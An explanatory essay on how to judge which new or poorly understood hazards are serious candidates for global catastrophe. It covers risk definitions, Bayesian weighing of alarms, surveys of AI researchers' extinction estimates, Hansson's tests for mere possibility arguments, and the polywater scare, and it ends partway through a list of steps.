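# How to Identify Serious Candidates for Global Catastrophe When the Hazard Is New, Rare and Hard to Assess

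## What makes a hazard a serious candidate for global catastrophe?

A global catastrophe is an event that severely damages humanity as a whole, rather than one country or region. Some proposed causes are natural, such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. Others come from human activity, such as nuclear war, climate change, engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence, or an attempt to cool the planet that goes wrong. Scientists who worked on the atomic bomb were among the first to raise such fears in public. An academic field followed in the 2000s, and its main centres have included the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (now closed) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The field is still small. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) reports 455 documents on "existential risk" and 131 on "global catastrophic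 risk" in a large database of academic literature.

Anyone can propose a new cause of global catastrophe by imagining a bad outcome, but proposed causes are harder to rule out. A technology that does not exist yet, for example, has no accident record that would justify dismissing it. Governments and research funders still have to decide which hazards deserve work. To do that, they need some agreement on terms, because people who argue about "catastrophic risk" often mean quite different things by both "catastrophic" and "risk".

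### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is a thing or process that could cause harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) lists fires, toxic materials, pathogens and information that spreads panic as examples. A hazard becomes a candidate risk when someone proposes it as a possible cause of global catastrophe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings of the word, among them the unwanted event itself, its cause and its probability. Since an influential study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975, many technical fields have used "risk" to mean expected value, the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. On that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion deaths equals the certain loss of a million lives. This average is a good guide to a year's road deaths,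 but it poorly describes a single event that either kills a billion people or does not happen. Aven and colleagues also list a fuller description of risk, which consists of the consequences, a measure of uncertainty about them, and the background knowledge behind both, including a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. For a new hazard, the strength of that knowledge may matter more than the numerical estimate of risk.

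Decision theorists also distinguish risk from uncertainty. People decide under risk when they know the probabilities, as in a bet on a fair die, and under uncertainty when they know them only partly or not at all. Almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, and treating its probabilities as known is a simplification, though often a useful one.

Sometimes people cannot even list the possible outcomes. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this "great uncertainty"; others call it "deep uncertainty". People in this position may not know what their options are, what could follow from each, or whether they can rely on the experts. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) uses the example of nanotechnology, whose critics feared, among other things, that self-replicating machines might one day replace the human race. Nobody knew whether such machines could be built or what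 they would look like. Hansson argued that ordinary risk analysis could contribute little, because it had been developed for well-defined dangers from well-known technologies.

### Two meanings of probability

A probability can be a frequency, meaning the share of times an event would occur if the same situation repeated forever. Analysts have to estimate that frequency from a finite record, which they can do with some confidence for a machine part that thousands of factories have run for decades.

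A probability can also be a degree of belief. In this sense, Aven and colleagues explain, a person who gives an event a probability of 10% is as unsure of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is red. The event doesn't have to be repeatable, so a degree of belief can apply to something that has never happened. But two well-informed people may hold different degrees of belief, and there may be no record that could settle their disagreement.

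Mixing the two senses can make estimates of different things look like rival answers to one question. Sundaram and Mani set two figures for volcanoes side by side: a 1 in 6 chance this century of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation, from Cassidy and Mani, and 1 in 10,000, from the philosopher Toby Ord. The first is an estimate of how often very large eruptions occur, based on physical traces of past ones. The second is Ord's degree of belief that a volcano will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The two figures are compatible, because a large eruption can be fairly likely while an existential catastrophe from one remains very unlikely.

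### How many deaths

From here on, a global catastrophe means an event that kills more than a billion people, about one in eight of those now alive. Other writers define it differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković counted a catastrophe as global if it caused ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of economic loss. Sundaram and Mani consider this the field's most widely used definition, but think its figures are fairly arbitrary. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a similar threshold of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, proposed the death of a tenth of the world's population. Kemp and colleagues, writing about climate change in 2022, chose the death of a quarter, together with severe disruption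 of systems such as food supply, to distinguish catastrophes without historical precedent. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has used a definition with no death count, which covers risks that could worsen humanity's very long-term trajectory.

Recent AI laws set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies the term "catastrophic risk" to the risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Legislators have good reason to care about incidents of that size, but a billion deaths is twenty million times as many as 50, so a model that poses a catastrophic risk under the statute may be far from able to cause a global catastrophe.

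The choice of threshold decides which hazards stay on the list. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 17 million to 100 million people, which exceeds a threshold of ten million deaths but not one of a tenth of humanity. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) judges nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. It also reports one team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sunlight, while another team expects less soot and milder effects. Nuclear war therefore belongs on a list of hazards that could kill a billion people, but perhaps not on a list of extinction threats.

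A threshold of a billion deaths is as arbitrary as the other figures, but it has two practical advantages. Critics can check whether a proposed mechanism could kill that many people, and nobody has to predict whether the survivors would rebuild. "Existential catastrophe" has neither advantage, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) finds that it is not completely clear what the concept means. The drawback of the billion-death threshold is that no past event meets it. Even the Black Death could not have, because the world had fewer than half a billion people at the time.

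### The record of past technologies

Most new technologies alarm somebody, but the historical record gives little support to alarm in general. Beckstead and Ord (2014) begin with that record in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter for the British government's chief scientific adviser. Over 150 years, average income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold, and life expectancy doubled from about 40 years to 80. They credit technology with a large part of this, though not all. They stress that these are net gains, which already account for the harm to health and the financial losses from industrial accidents, pollution and faulty products. Anyone who had forecast a worldwide disaster from each new invention would have been wrong repeatedly, so novelty alone is a bad predictor of catastrophe.

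Beckstead and Ord themselves point out that good governance may have held the harms down, in which case the record does not show that new technologies are safe when left alone. An average of past results also cannot reveal the risk of a rare and very large loss. If a technology had a 1% chance per century of killing a billion people, there would be a better than 98% chance that this had not happened after 150 years, and the income and life expectancy figures would then look just as good.

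Technology's good record justifies a low starting estimate of the risk of catastrophe from an invention picked at random, but it is very weak evidence about the few inventions with some means of reaching everyone. The philosophers Beckstead and Ord therefore make an exception for unprecedented risks that could threaten large parts of the globe, or human survival. Nuclear weapons were the first technology that made it possible to destroy most of the world's population, and President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Beckstead and Ord name engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence and geoengineering (deliberate alteration of the climate) as possible further cases in the coming decades. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a Future of Humanity Institute policy brief to which both contributed, explains that such risks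 need separate treatment because there are no historical frequencies from which to estimate them, and nobody can learn to manage them by trial and error.

### A working definition

Arguments about global catastrophe often conflate three claims: that people are worried about X, that X could conceivably cause a catastrophe, and that X is a serious candidate. Each needs different evidence. An opinion poll or an open letter can show that people are worried. A story that doesn't contradict itself is enough to show that a catastrophe is conceivable, and Hansson calls an argument that moves straight from such a story to a conclusion a mere possibility argument. For X to be a serious candidate, someone must have described how it would lead to the deaths, and competent people must have looked for flaws in that description.

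Hormone-disrupting chemicals show that a hazard can be a reasonable worry without being an established extinction threat. Researchers have linked them to declining fertility, which could conceivably continue until populations collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls for more research on these chemicals but thinks it premature to treat them as an extinction threat. They don't fit the billion-death definition either, because even a steep fall in births doesn't add to the number of deaths.

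A hazard counts as a serious candidate when it meets five conditions:

- someone has stated a definite cause;
- there is a described path from that cause to deaths on a global scale;
- the path is consistent with known science;
- no known limit would stop it on the way;
- the case has survived informed criticism.

"Nanotechnology" is too broad to be a cause. A machine that copies itself from common materials is specific enough for a chemist to challenge. For the path from cause to catastrophe, Sundaram and Mani describe a useful scheme by Avin and colleagues, who break a catastrophe into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the harm globally, and a failure to prevent or mitigate it. With a large asteroid, food production fails because the sky darkens, dust from the impact spreads over a large area, and nobody can deflect the object. Simple arithmetic rules out many paths.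 A disease that kills 1% of those it infects would kill about 80 million people if it infected everyone on Earth. To reach a billion deaths, it would also have to kill people indirectly, such as through a breakdown of food and water supplies.

Consistency with known science is a deliberately weak condition. It excludes only paths to catastrophe that contradict something well established. A hazard can meet the condition even if nobody has built the technology involved or shown that it will work.

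A hazard is a more serious candidate when little limits the harm it can do. Natural selection restrains natural pathogens, because one that was virulent and transmissible enough would eliminate its own hosts. Beckstead and Ord argue that engineering could remove this restraint, and they cite experiments on mousepox, a virus that doesn't normally kill mice. In 2001 Australian researchers accidentally produced a version that killed 60% of infected mice, including mice immune to the original. By 2003 another team had raised the figure to 100%, though it also found therapies that protected the animals. The experiments are good evidence that laboratory work can make a virus more lethal, but they aren't evidence that such a virus would spread around the world or that anything similar would happen in people.

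Informed criticism has to give reasons. In 2009 about twenty leading AI researchers met to discuss the social effects of their field, and the group that considered long-term outcomes reported general scepticism about a large-scale loss of control over intelligent machines. Beckstead and Ord object that the panel did not explain its scepticism and included no representatives of the researchers who were concerned. An unexplained verdict does not change whether a hazard is a serious candidate. In 2012 Müller and Bostrom polled the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and the median of the 29 who replied gave an 8% probability to an "extremely bad" outcome from machines able to do most human jobs. That result does not change the hazard's status either, because on its own it records personal confidence and contains no argument that a critic could test.

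This working definition is unofficial, and some researchers would dislike its emphasis on a single cause. Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) describe hazards as interacting with existing weaknesses in the global system, with amplification within that system causing much of the damage. For example, a moderate volcanic eruption near major shipping lanes and undersea cables might matter more than its size suggests. The definition can cover this case if the described path includes those weaknesses. It is poorly suited to a slow accumulation of problems with no dominant cause, and a screen based on it could miss such a case.

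Meeting the five conditions also doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. A large asteroid easily meets them, and one about ten kilometres across is the leading explanation for the mass extinction 66 million years ago. But astronomers have identified the trajectories of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the chance that one of that size will hit the Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. Impacts themselves are rare but not new or especially hard to assess, because craters record past impacts and telescopes can search for asteroids that might hit in the future. The effect of an impact on modern civilisation is much less certain.

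Some hazards, such as the mirror bacteria that a group of biologists warned about in 2024, are organisms that no laboratory has yet made, so there are no earlier outbreaks to count. If such an organism existed and the yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, ten years would pass without one about 99% of the time, so observers would learn almost nothing from a quiet decade. Biologists must use related cases and partial experiments to infer whether immune systems would recognise the organism and whether predators would eat it, because the complete test would be a release. Astronomers can narrow their estimate of asteroid risk with more telescope time, but experts assessing the organism have to argue over each step of the mechanism, and any probability they offer is a degree of belief.

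## What does alarm about a technology show?

When a hazard has no accident record, the first evidence is often that somebody is worried. An open letter or a resignation is some evidence of danger, though not proof, if people raise alarms about dangerous things more often than about harmless ones. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often they do so.

### Alarm and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule tells people how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Applied to an alarm, it reads:

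odds of danger after the alarm = odds before × (chance of alarm if dangerous ÷ chance of alarm if harmless)

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 new technologies are dangerous, and that 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones provoke alarm. That makes 80 true alarms and 1,980 false ones, so an alarm raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 4%. Now suppose that 50% of the dangerous technologies but only 1% of the harmless ones provoke a more selective kind of alarm. That makes 50 true alarms and 99 false ones, so this kind of alarm raises the probability to about 34%.

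| Kind of alarm (invented figures) | True alarms | False alarms | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger if there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common: 80% of dangerous cases, 20% of harmless | 80 | 1,980 | 3.9% | 0.25% |
| Selective: 50% of dangerous cases, 1% of harmless | 50 | 99 | 34% | 0.5% |

The selective alarm is much better evidence even though it misses half the dangers, because it multiplies the odds of danger by 50 instead of 4. The starting probability matters just as much. If 1 technology in 10,000 were dangerous, the selective alarm would raise the probability of danger to only 0.5%.

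Nobody can fill in the table with real figures for global catastrophe, because no technology has yet killed a billion people and there are no cases in which to count how often a warning came first. History provides more evidence for the other half of the ratio, which is how often people are alarmed by something that turns out to be fairly harmless.

### Fears that recur

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes how politicians respond to each panic by asking scientists for answers, the scientists start almost from nothing, and the debate moves to a newer technology before they have finished. In 1941 an American paediatrician, Mary Preston, reported that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Similar worries followed about television, video games and social media.

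This history suggests that general public alarm belongs in the first row of the table. The history is weaker evidence about fears of mass death, since nobody proposed a way for radio drama to cause it. Collections of past panics also tend to leave out the worries that proved right. For example, few people would now describe public health scientists' warnings against leaded petrol in the 1920s as a panic.

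Fear of intelligent machines is old too, even among computer scientists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. No takeover has happened since, but that is little evidence of who was right, because nobody in 1973 had a machine capable of one.

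### What makes a warning informative

A warning is stronger evidence of danger when the speaker would probably have kept quiet had the technology been harmless. Expertise helps if it is relevant to the warning. A virologist can judge whether a virus would spread between people, but may know little about whether food supplies would survive the epidemic. Working closely with a technology does not always make people more certain about it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier sociological work that found more uncertainty among the people closest to a technology than among those one step removed.

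A warning that states a mechanism is better at separating real hazards from false ones, because critics can check the mechanism and a mistaken speaker may have to withdraw the warning. When several people give the same warning, it is stronger evidence if they reached it independently. If one alarm of the common kind multiplies the odds by 4, two independent ones multiply them by 16 and raise a 1% probability to about 14%. If the second person is repeating the first, the probability rises only to about 4%. A letter with a thousand signatures can therefore provide little more evidence than a letter with ten, if everyone signed after reading the same argument.

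People also have less reason to raise a false alarm when it would harm their own interests. Some of the biologists who warned against mirror bacteria in 2024 had earlier hoped to make them. CBS News reported in September 2026 that, after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, a leading researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that other prominent researchers backed the warning. One of them, Paul Christiano, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

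Employees who warn that their employer's product is dangerous have something to lose, and those who resign give up more than those who only sign a statement. Their warnings are therefore better evidence than an outsider's. But calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may help a company attract investors. The researchers also belong to a fairly small field and know one another's arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of signatories suggests.

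Reassurance should be weighed the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a panel of a field's leaders would issue a reassuring report about 90% of harmless technologies and 60% of dangerous ones. Such a report would lower a 4% probability of danger only to about 2.7%. A reassuring report that gave its reasons, and that outside critics had tried and failed to refute, could lower it much further.

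### A sceptical panel and a worried survey

Beckstead and Ord's chapter examines a case in which AI researchers seemed to send both signals. The sceptical signal came from the 2009 panel. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, had set it up in 2008. Under its terms of reference, reproduced in AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, members were to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the long-term future.

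*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel was also sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The group wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". The closest the interim report comes to giving that rationale is a remark that AI had advanced gracefully, at a pace its own scientists found somewhat disappointing. Panel members still favoured more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that technical work could estimate its likelihood.

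Slow progress may have been the reason for the panel's reassurance, but it did not last. Five years later, in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. By then a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear, which the panel had not named as a condition that would change its assessment.

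The signal of concern came from a survey by Müller and Bostrom, who sent a questionnaire to 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. They asked respondents to assume that machines able to do most human jobs would exist one day, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The most-cited researchers gave an average of 8% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Members of a Greek AI association gave 6%. People who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted gave 18% in one group and 24% in the other, so the answer could differ fourfold depending on who was asked. These figures are means, although Beckstead and Ord present the 8% as the median respondent's answer. A few very worried people can raise a mean, so the typical respondent may have given a lower figure.

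Those who declined may also have differed from those who answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused because he thought the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level machines sooner than their colleagues did. This is some evidence that the original respondents were not all enthusiasts, but it concerns only the expected dates, and three people are too few to represent everyone who did not reply.

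Beckstead and Ord treat both the survey and the panel with caution. They argue that AI researchers are experts in building AI systems, not in forecasting how those systems will affect society. Predictions about AI also have a mixed record, and 71 of the 100 most-cited researchers did not reply to the survey. The panel gave no reasons and included no critics. Beckstead and Ord also doubt that it described the field's opinion accurately, because the survey suggested wider concern and Stuart Russell, author of the most-used AI textbook, had begun to speak publicly of an existential risk.

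They conclude from the two together that nobody could rule out a genuine risk, and that governments should investigate further. "Cannot be ruled out" is a very low bar, and their case rests more on the fact that some of the people who knew the technology best thought the danger far from negligible, while those who disagreed had not explained why.

### Later surveys of AI researchers

Much larger surveys have since fixed some of these weaknesses. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. Each was randomly given one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

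- how likely future AI advances are to cause it, at any time (median answer 5%);
- how likely human inability to control advanced AI is to cause it (10%);
- how likely AI advances are to cause it within the next 100 years (5%).

The second question describes one way the first outcome could happen, so its probability should be no higher, but the median answer was twice as high. Wording also changed the forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues take such effects as a sign that the answers are not an accurate guide to the future.

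Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who had sat on the 2009 panel, declined to answer the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that their framing promoted the idea of an existential threat. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to the related criticism that worried people were more eager to take part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Among those who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median answer was still 5%.

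That last result is a good answer to the charge that campaigners inflated the figure. It also makes the figure less informative about the danger, because people who have barely considered a question can offer little more than a first impression. The wording covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so the figure doesn't give the probability that a billion people will die.

O'Donovan and colleagues thought that asking for probabilities hid the diversity of researchers' views, so in mid-2024 they asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use, misuse or misinformation. The survey had 4,260 usable responses, about 4% of the 99,516 people invited. (The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started.) O'Donovan and colleagues offer the result as a corrective to the attention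 that existential risk receives. But a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, so the two surveys do not contradict each other.

Self-selection can have a much larger effect than any of these wording choices. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the first of the three above. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers.

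Newer results suggest more concern. The subtitle of AI Impacts' 2024 survey round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, so the gap between those figures does not measure a trend. Researchers may also want to slow down because of many worries other than mass death.

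### The dispute over Climate Endgame

Climate scientists have argued over whether their field exaggerates extreme outcomes or neglects them. In *Climate Endgame* (PNAS, 2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues called the possibility that climate change could cause worldwide collapse or extinction "dangerously underexplored". They cited an analysis showing that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change covered warming of 3°C or more too little, given its likelihood. They also suggested that climate scientists tend to err on the side of least drama, because they fear accusations of alarmism and work by consensus. If so, calm statements from the field are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

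Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that catastrophic risks should be neither understated nor overstated. They argued that climate research already relies heavily on scenarios with very high emissions, which they considered increasingly implausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that studying high emissions is different from studying how warming could lead to mass death, and that strong climate feedbacks could produce extreme warming even from moderate emissions.

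Both complaints can be correct. Researchers may use an extreme emissions scenario in thousands of papers on crops or sea level while hardly anyone traces the path from failed harvests to war and famine. The number of alarming papers is therefore a poor measure of how well researchers have examined a catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues included the question of which mechanisms could cause mass death as one of four on their proposed research agenda, and did not claim to have traced the full path themselves.

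### When nobody is worried

In the table, silence lowers the probability of danger from 1% to 0.25% for the common alarm, but only to 0.5% for the selective one. Both figures depend on the assumption that people notice at least half of all dangers. If nobody has looked for dangers, there will be no alarm whether or not the technology is dangerous, so silence is not evidence either way.

Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators in about 1930, but it was not until 1974 that Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. CFCs had seemed a great improvement on the toxic and flammable refrigerants they replaced. Thomas Midgley, one of their inventors, demonstrated their safety by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. This showed that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable, but it did not test what the gas would do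 in the stratosphere.

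## When is a bare possibility worth taking seriously?

Testing cannot rule out every danger from a technology, however thorough it is, because nobody can list everything the technology might do. An opponent can therefore always point to a disaster that no test has excluded. Some of these warnings still deserve attention, and Hansson has proposed a way to identify them.

### The form of the argument

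A mere possibility argument, as Hansson sets it out, has two premises and a conclusion. The negative version runs:

1. Action A can lead to outcome B.
2. B should not happen.
3. Therefore nobody should do A.

In the positive version of the argument, B is desirable and the conclusion is that people should do A. If A is the development of nanotechnology and B is a new means of mind control, the argument counts against nanotechnology. An argument of the same form counts in favour of nanotechnology if B is a device that clears deposits from arteries. Neither version includes a premise about how likely B is.

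Sometimes a speaker can say how often a possible harm occurs. Hansson imagines a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill him and replies that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. The person who warned him answers that smoking kills about half of smokers prematurely. The smoker can't dismiss that frequency by naming other things that might be deadly. For a new technology there is often no such figure, so the debate has to remain about what is possible.

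Anyone can produce arguments from bare possibility without limit. Almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war, and so could a failure to act. People debate only a small selection of these possibilities, and the selection may be biased. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson warns that if a rich or passionate group campaigns on one side of an issue and nobody campaigns on the other, all the possibilities will seem to support the same side.

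Some mere possibility arguments are good ones. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Another visitor tells him to stop because it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should obviously put it down, since he gives up only a joke by doing so. Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ, because they might prove toxic after many years of use. The devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, and stopping the research would mean giving up that chance.

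### Two tests

Hansson offers two tests for finding such differences. In both, a critic constructs a rival possibility and compares it with the original one.

In the test of alternative effects, the critic keeps the action the same and looks for another possible effect that would be a reason to go ahead. The original argument fails if this effect is at least as plausible as the feared one, and at least as important to bring about as the feared one is to prevent. One of Hansson's examples is the fear that armies will use insect-sized flying robots to attack. Armies could also use them to spy, and good intelligence on both sides might make war less likely. A defender can reply that terrorists could use the robots too, and the critic can answer that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson doesn't decide who wins, but each side has now had to state an assumption about what makes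 war more likely, which others can examine.

To apply the test of alternative causes, the critic considers whether an equally bad outcome would be just as plausible without the action. If so, the argument fails. For example, some people object that nanotechnology could create a "nano divide" between those who have it and those who do not. Hansson replies that any useful new technology would probably do the same, including any that received the funding instead. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Cheap desalination is not a reason to fund nanotechnology in particular until someone outlines how nanotechnology would achieve it, because the solution might come from biotechnology.

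Hansson notes that if the two effects are equally plausible and equally important, a critic who defeats an argument in this way has removed one reason against the action but has not given a reason for it. The technology may still be dangerous in some other way.

Hansson's 2020 article applies the same reasoning to the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. Science cannot exclude this with absolute certainty, but it also cannot exclude that merry-go-rounds or ice cream with strawberries might cause autism, or that the vaccine might protect against it. Here there is also direct evidence against the claim, since studies have found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Nobody has been able to describe a plausible mechanism either.

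The first test will seldom rule out a fear of global catastrophe. Few benefits matter as much as a billion deaths, so the critic would have to find one that does, such as preventing a different catastrophe. The second test is more useful because it compares one catastrophe with another. It rules out vague fears such as "this could lead to nuclear war", which apply to far too many things, but not the fear of a self-replicating machine, since that danger would not exist if nobody built one.

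### Dangers that nobody has named

Both tests need a named outcome, but sometimes people worry that something unforeseen will go wrong. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson (2005) imagines a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better than the common earthworm and would eventually replace it. Even if biologists had answered every specific worry, such as erosion or disease, Hansson thinks it would not be irrational to oppose the release because of possible harmful effects that nobody had thought of. He takes the same view of a plan to put a chemical into the stratosphere.

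If such a worry were always sufficient, nobody could decide anything. Hansson therefore uses four criteria, which he first proposed in 1996:

- Asymmetry of uncertainty: one option is much more uncertain than the other. A second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might a decision not to build it. Releasing the earthworm is far more uncertain than not releasing it.
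- Novelty: unknown dangers come mainly from new and untested phenomena.
- No limit in space or time: unknown effects matter more if they could spread worldwide or last indefinitely, as with pesticides that do not break down.
- Interference with a complex system in balance: an ecosystem or the atmosphere may never recover its balance after a major disturbance.

Hansson treats asymmetry as necessary but not sufficient. He gives no rule for how many of the other three must also hold.

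### The polywater scare

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist at a provincial Soviet institute, condensed water vapour in a hair-thin glass tube and found that the liquid had separated into two parts, the lower one denser than ordinary water. Boris Deryagin, who directed the Institute of Physical Chemistry in Moscow, gradually took over the research. Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020) recounts that his team measured the dense liquid's freezing point at about −40°C and its boiling point at about 200°C. Deryagin came to believe that this liquid was the most stable form of water, and that any ordinary water touching it would eventually turn into it.

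A British team at Unilever reproduced the liquid. In June 1969 the American chemist Ellis Lippincott and his colleagues reported in *Science* that its spectrum matched no known substance. They suggested that the water molecules had joined into a polymer, which they called polywater. In October the physicist Frank Donahoe warned in *Nature* that polywater was "the most dangerous material on earth". He wanted scientists to treat it like the deadliest virus until somebody had shown it was safe.

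Donahoe did describe a mechanism. According to The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?*, he feared that polywater molecules outside the laboratory would act as nuclei around which ordinary water would turn into more polywater. Time's *Unnatural Water* reports that he thought this could stop all life processes and leave the Earth looking much like Venus. Lippincott considered the danger slight. His co-worker Robert Stromberg received letters accusing him of destroying the world.

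One strong objection required no experiment. If polywater was more stable than ordinary water and formed where water met glass or quartz, it should have converted the oceans long ago. *Polywater*, a Canadian government report (Manning, Adams and colleagues, 1972), attributes a version of this argument to the chemist Joel Hildebrand. Water had been in contact with silica, the main ingredient of glass and quartz, for millions of years, so he could not see why any ordinary water was left if silica catalysed the change.

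Chemical analysis settled whether polywater existed. At a symposium in Pennsylvania in April 1970, Lippincott said that he had found impurities and was having trouble repeating his results. Denis Rousseau, a researcher at Bell Labs, reported high concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride in his own samples. When he aimed a laser at one, it burned and turned brown, which pure water would not do. He later found that sweat wrung from his T-shirt after a game of handball had a spectrum matching that of polywater, and he published the result in *Science* in January 1971. Manning and colleagues tried to make larger quantities of the liquid and concluded that theirs was mainly a solution of silicic acid, and that silicate from the glass explained its odd properties. The laboratories had different contaminants, but none needed a new form of water to explain its results. Even Deryagin gave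 up the idea two years after Rousseau's paper.

Hansson argues that if scientists had heeded the warning, nobody would have tried to replicate the experiments, and we might still not know that polywater doesn't exist. This goes a little further than Donahoe's words, because laboratories study deadly viruses under strict containment, and similar rules for polywater would have allowed some replication. But those rules would probably have excluded many of the groups that found the contamination, so the scare could have lasted much longer.

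Polywater does well on the four criteria if we go by what its supporters believed in 1969. Only some of the entries below come directly from Hansson's discussion, and the rest are based on his definitions.

| Proposal | More uncertain than the alternative? | Novel? | No limit in space or time? | Disturbs a complex system in balance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making polywater, as its supporters understood it in 1969 | Yes | Apparently | Yes, if it converts ordinary water | Yes, the oceans and all life |
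| Building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark | No | No | No, apart from far-fetched chains of events | Very little |
| Releasing a new earthworm | Yes | Yes | Yes, it would replace the common earthworm | Yes, the soil |
| Releasing a new chemical into the stratosphere | Usually | Yes | Yes, if the chemical persists | Yes, the atmosphere |

(The stratospheric entry is "usually" because a release meant to cool the planet has an uncertain alternative, which is to let the warming continue.)

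The criteria help people judge how serious an unknown danger would be, but not whether its possible cause exists. They exclude the bridge, but they put polywater, which doesn't exist, in the same group as the earthworm. Only polywater's entry for novelty is open to challenge, since Hildebrand's argument implies that nature would already have made the substance.

Hansson later wrote that there was no obvious reason to single out polywater from other chemically implausible disaster scenarios. A newly synthesised chemical might conceivably start a chain reaction that destroys the ozone layer, but a ban on all chemical synthesis would also end the development of new medicines. His comparison is a little unfair to the people of 1969, because polywater, unlike the imaginary ozone destroyer, had a published spectrum and laboratories in three countries working on it.

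### The five-step procedure

In 2011 Hansson combined the tests and criteria into a procedure that handles polywater better, because the scientific evaluation comes early:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining arguments are by novelty, the lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems.
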